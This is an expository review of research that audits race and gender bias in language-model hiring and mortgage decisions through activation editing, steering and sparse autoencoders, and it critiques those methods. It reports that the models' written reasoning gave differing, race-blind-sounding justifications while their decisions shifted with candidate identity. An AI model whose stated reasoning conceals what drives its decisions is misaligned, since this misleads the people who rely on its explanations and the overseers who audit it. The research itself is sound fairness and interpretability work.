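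The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men in every model that developed them. Meta's text praised a wide range of backgrounds, which might have encouraged this, but the gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted those passages. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

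The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it wherever there was a significant gap, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams, who had about 20 years of mostly military IT experience, writing that her skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, writing that the lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep him out of the top tier. A single reversal could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the average gap of 10 to 11 points in this test.

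Removing candidates' names doesn't necessarily remove cues about their race. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the names and added one line about membership in a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. The open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

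A college also signals prestige and region, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge. They reduced the regional difference by choosing two colleges in Washington, DC, and two in Atlanta. Prestige is unlikely to explain the direction of the gap, because a model that rewarded prestige would probably have favoured Georgetown and Emory, which usually place higher in US rankings.

### Editing the directions

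To close the gaps in the four open models, the researchers edited the models' internal activity. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of model-written scenarios. For each direction $d$, they subtracted one group's average vector from the other's, divided each dimension by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gives $u_d$. They then computed the midpoint $b_d$ between the two groups' average positions along $u_d$ and moved every vector $v$ to that point:

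$$v' = v - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} \big(v \cdot u_d - b_d\big)\, u_d$$

Suppose White applicants average 6 along the race direction and Black applicants average 2. The edit moves each application to the midpoint, 4, so one at 7 moves down by 3 and one at 1 moves up by 3. The edit was applied at every layer and token position.

This edit applies one rule to everyone, unlike Cook and Kazinnik's adjustment for a single racial group, so a lender could use it without recording race. Its effect on candidates still varied with their starting points.

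The edit cut the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college cue, although the directions came from names. Karvonen and Marks treat this as their strongest evidence that the college names acted through race. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because if the direction also carries social class, holding it at the midpoint would remove an effect of class too.

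The edit had a downside, which differed between models. The next table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and the share of candidates it accepted when the prompt included employer details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
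| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The researchers attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain why Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67% after the edit. The largest gap they saw in any combination of model, employer and instruction was 15 points. Even with a gap that large, the favoured group's rate before the edit would have been 61% and the other group's 46%, so candidates in general did better after the edit than the favoured group had before. Either the direction carried something besides race and gender that made the model less likely to accept candidates, or the edit disrupted the model. Gemma-3 12B also lost the most accuracy on MMLU, which fits the second possibility. In the short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance changed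 by at most 1.8 points.

The Gemma-3 models also could no longer give valid answers when the researchers set the position along the direction to zero instead of to the midpoint.

The edit also leaves some information about race behind. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (4, 1) in two dimensions whose standard deviations are 4 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1), which is then scaled to length 1 to get the direction. Fixing the position along this direction removes (2.5, 2.5) of the difference and leaves (1.5, −1.5), about half the original length. The groups now have the same position along the chosen direction, but their averages at that layer still differ. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the edit was meant to remove race's effect on hiring decisions, not all information about race. An auditor who measures only the remaining internal difference could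 wrongly conclude that the edit did nothing.

### Fair mortgage decisions and a growing internal difference

Tripathy and Buckmann examined the opposite case, in which the internal difference is clear but the decisions show no gap. Gemma-3-12B, the model they used for mortgage decisions, approved about 27% of applications under either set of names, and the margins of approval over denial matched too. Its approval rate rose with the applicant's credit score, so its decisions did depend on the files.

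The average difference between the two groups' vectors grew through the layers until the final one, where its length fell from about 1,200 to about 8. The vectors themselves also grew, so the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the residual stream:

$$\tilde h = h \pm \alpha\,\mu$$

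This is called activation steering. A plus sign pushes an application toward the Black average, a minus sign pushes it toward the White average, and $\alpha$, which ranged from 5 to 40, sets the strength. The experiment started with 100 matched pairs, of which the model approved 32 under White-associated names and 31 under Black-associated ones.

Pushing the 32 approved White-named applications toward the Black average at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials. Pushes in early and late layers had little effect. Other combinations of group, starting decision and direction changed far fewer decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model keeps a biased association between race and creditworthiness but suppresses its effect on the output, and that this bias is one-sided.

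They also took the difference from late layers, where it is longest, and added it at layer 24. Adding the difference from layer 46 at a strength of 10 reversed all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the late difference is a meaningful signal and not accumulated noise. They also report that rewording the instructions or training the model a little further could make it treat the groups differently. This shows that fair outputs can be fragile, but not that the steered direction is the reason.

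### Testing the mortgage inference

The strength of the push is a reason for caution. The difference $\mu$ is the average effect of swapping the names, so a strength of 1 corresponds to a real change of name. The smallest push in the experiment had a strength of 5, and the most effective had a strength of 40. Because $\mu$ is 1% as long as the stream's vector, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the stream's, which is a larger change than any applicant's name would cause.

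The late-layer experiment probably used even larger pushes, because the difference vector at layer 46 is longer than the one at layer 24. If it were ten times as long, a strength of 10 would add a vector as long as the whole stream at layer 24. The late-layer difference may therefore have a greater effect because it is larger, not because it carries a clearer racial signal. Scaling both vectors to the same length before comparing them would distinguish between these explanations.

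The one-sided pattern may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a push toward the Black average lowers every margin by exactly 3 and a push toward the White average raises every margin by exactly 3, so the effect is symmetric. Suppose also that approved applicants have margins of 1.5 and denied applicants have margins of −5.

| Application | Push toward | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
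|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Black average | 1.5 | −1.5 | changes to denial |
| Black name, approved | White average | 1.5 | 4.5 | stays approved |
| White name, denied | Black average | −5 | −8 | stays denied |
| Black name, denied | White average | −5 | −2 | stays denied |

Only one of the four decisions changes, as in the experiment. Two of the others could not have changed, because the push moves them further from the cutoff. The only test of asymmetry is whether pushing denied Black-named applications toward the White average turns them into approvals. This rarely happened, but the model denied nearly three-quarters of the applications, and many of those may have been far from the cutoff. Comparing how far the margins moved, instead of counting changed decisions, would show whether the effect is one-sided.

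The results for Qwen2.5-14B add to the doubt. In that model, steering reversed approvals most effectively when the researchers pushed Black-named applications toward the White average. If the vectors represented a common stereotype about creditworthiness, one would expect them to work in the same direction in both models. The researchers instead take the opposite pattern to mean that each model suppresses the signal in its own way. It may also be that a very large push tends to produce denials, and each model happens to be more sensitive on one side.

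A control experiment may not decide between these explanations. It steered with placebo vectors, which are differences between names from the same racial group, and these were much less effective at reversing decisions. But the placebo vectors are much shorter than the race vector, and as Tripathy and Buckmann describe their procedure, the strength multiplies each vector's own length. If a placebo vector is one-fifth as long, steering with it at a strength of 40 gives the same push as steering with the race vector at a strength of 8, which may be too weak to reverse many decisions with any vector.

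Placebo vectors are also short because the order of the names in a pair such as Emily and Anne is arbitrary, so differences between individual names largely cancel when the researcher averages over many pairs. Differences between Black-associated and White-associated names don't cancel, because the order is always the same. The short placebo vectors are therefore good evidence that the model represents a systematic difference between the groups, but weak evidence that this difference has an unusually strong effect on decisions. A fairer control would use placebo vectors and random directions of the same length as the race vector.

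The remaining concern is that steering may damage the model. Steering Llama-3.1-8B did not reliably reverse decisions, and at the layers where it had an effect, the total probability of the answers A and B fell below 0.5, so the model no longer followed the instruction to reply with one of the two letters. Because the experiment allowed only A or B as the output, even a badly disrupted model still produced a decision, and counting reversed decisions could not reveal the damage. The researchers report this collapse only for Llama, and they attribute it to the model's size rather than treating it as evidence that Llama is robust.

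They also looked for race features using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activity into thousands of learned features, only a few of them active at a time. At four layers of Gemma-3, they ranked features by how much their activity differed between Black-named and White-named applications, after controlling for the financial details. None of the top features had an evident connection to race. Race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to learn a separate feature for it.

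Karvonen and Marks got a more encouraging result by ranking features differently. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each autoencoder feature about a quarter of the way through the model affected the margin of "yes" over "no". Models with more race-related or gender-related features near the top of the ranking tended to show larger gaps once the prompt included employer details. But Karvonen and Marks tested few models and worried that they had found the pattern by chance, and the method was inconsistent at predicting which anti-bias instructions would fail.

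### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Even an intervention of normal size can create an effect that the model doesn't have on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction instead of a whole component. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch takes the position along $v$ from run A and leaves everything else in run B unchanged:

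$$h_B' = h_B + \big(v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B\big)\, v$$

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it were active. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it on to the output. For an input of 2, the unit values are (2, 0, 2), and for an input of 6, they are (6, 0, 6).

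Patching from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 changes the units to (4, 2, 2) and the output to 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The network behaves as if its input had changed from 2 to 6. But the patch did this by using the variation in unit 1, which never affected the output, to switch on unit 2, which had never carried any information.

In a lending model, unit 1 could encode the applicant's race without affecting any later component, and unit 2 could be a pattern that would cause a denial but never occurs with real applications. Patching along a mixture of the two would make race appear to drive denials even though the model's decisions don't depend on it.

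Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They trained a direction so that patching it would make the model favour the wrong name, once in the neurons of MLP layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the two names are tied.

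| Patch | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole layer or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole layer even increased the margin slightly. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the layer learned. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect when they removed the part that the name-copying heads don't read, so they consider it a faithful description of the model's computation.

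They don't claim to have proved that every such direction is an illusion. The layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. They think this is less likely, because their argument implies that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain such a pair.

The finding by Makelov and colleagues is less of a threat to race directions than it may seem, because Karvonen and Marks, like Tripathy and Buckmann, changed the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem. Neither study trained its directions to change the output. But Makelov and colleagues also define a dormant direction, one whose values on real inputs hardly affect the output, although other values would. The race direction in Gemma-3 could be dormant, since changing the applicant's name left the mortgage decisions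 almost unchanged and only much larger pushes along the direction reversed them.

Because changing a name changes everything the name affects, the paired audit alone can't show whether the race direction has no effect or has one that something else cancels. The auditor can test this with the patch above, using the race direction as $v$, Emily's run as A and Lakisha's as B. If the margin hardly moves, the direction is dormant for these applications. If it moves by 0.7 while the whole gap is 0.1, race does affect the computation and another effect offsets it. Both findings are compatible with equal approval rates, but only the second supports the claim that the model is suppressing a hidden bias.

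### A direction for competence

A direction that represents something other than race can still be relevant to a bias audit. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller asked whether a person's race or gender changes how competent the model represents that person to be. They averaged a model's internal vectors over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences from self-described beginners. The difference is a direction, and a person's competence score is the position of the model's activity along it.

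They tested it on the same 111 IT résumés, with names that signalled race and gender. The table shows how much a push along the direction, at one middle layer, changed the share of candidates that each model would hire:

| Model | Pushed toward beginner | No push | Pushed toward expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

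The direction can therefore change decisions, but it may not carry a racial or gender bias into them. The next table gives the hiring rate and average competence score for each group without any push. Scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.8%, 34.94 | 50.5%, 35.05 | 48.6%, 34.91 | 47.7%, 35.07 |
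| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4%, 67.16 | 78.4%, 67.01 | 76.6%, 67.22 | 80.2%, 67.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.5%, 0.167 | 94.6%, 0.163 | 95.5%, 0.167 | 95.5%, 0.164 |

The hiring rates don't differ significantly between demographic groups, which is consistent with what Karvonen and Marks found for prompts without employer details. The largest difference, in Gemma-2-2B, is four résumés out of 111. The paper's main text concludes that the internal signals behind hiring differ between groups even though the hiring rates don't, but its appendix reports no significant differences in the scores either. The appendix's results therefore don't show a hidden bias in the hiring task.

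This result doesn't rule out a difference between groups. In Gemma-2-9B, hired candidates scored on average only 0.37 higher than rejected ones (67.46 against 67.09), while the group averages differed by at most 0.27. If that group difference were real, it would not be negligible compared with the gap between hired and rejected candidates. Finding out whether it is real would take more résumés and a comparison of the same résumé under different names.

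The evidence for different scores comes mainly from a second task, in which users asked work-related questions and stated their race, gender or income. Scores computed from Gemma-2-2B's activity were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, and those from Gemma-2-9B's activity were higher for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. These differences shrank when users also stated a relevant occupation. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. The paper is not entirely consistent here either, because the caption of the figure showing these results describes the race and gender differences as not significant.

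Llama-3-8B is the clearest example of why changing a model's decisions by pushing it along a direction doesn't identify what caused them. Pushing toward "beginner" cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet the few candidates it rejected without any push often had slightly higher competence scores than those it hired. Pushing against a collaboration direction also lowered the hiring rate, to 85.4%, and pushing against an adaptability direction lowered it to 88.5%. Most of the directions for work-related traits overlapped heavily, so a push along one also moved the others. An auditor who steered only with the competence direction would conclude that Llama hires on competence, even though its decisions without steering slightly favored candidates with lower competence scores.
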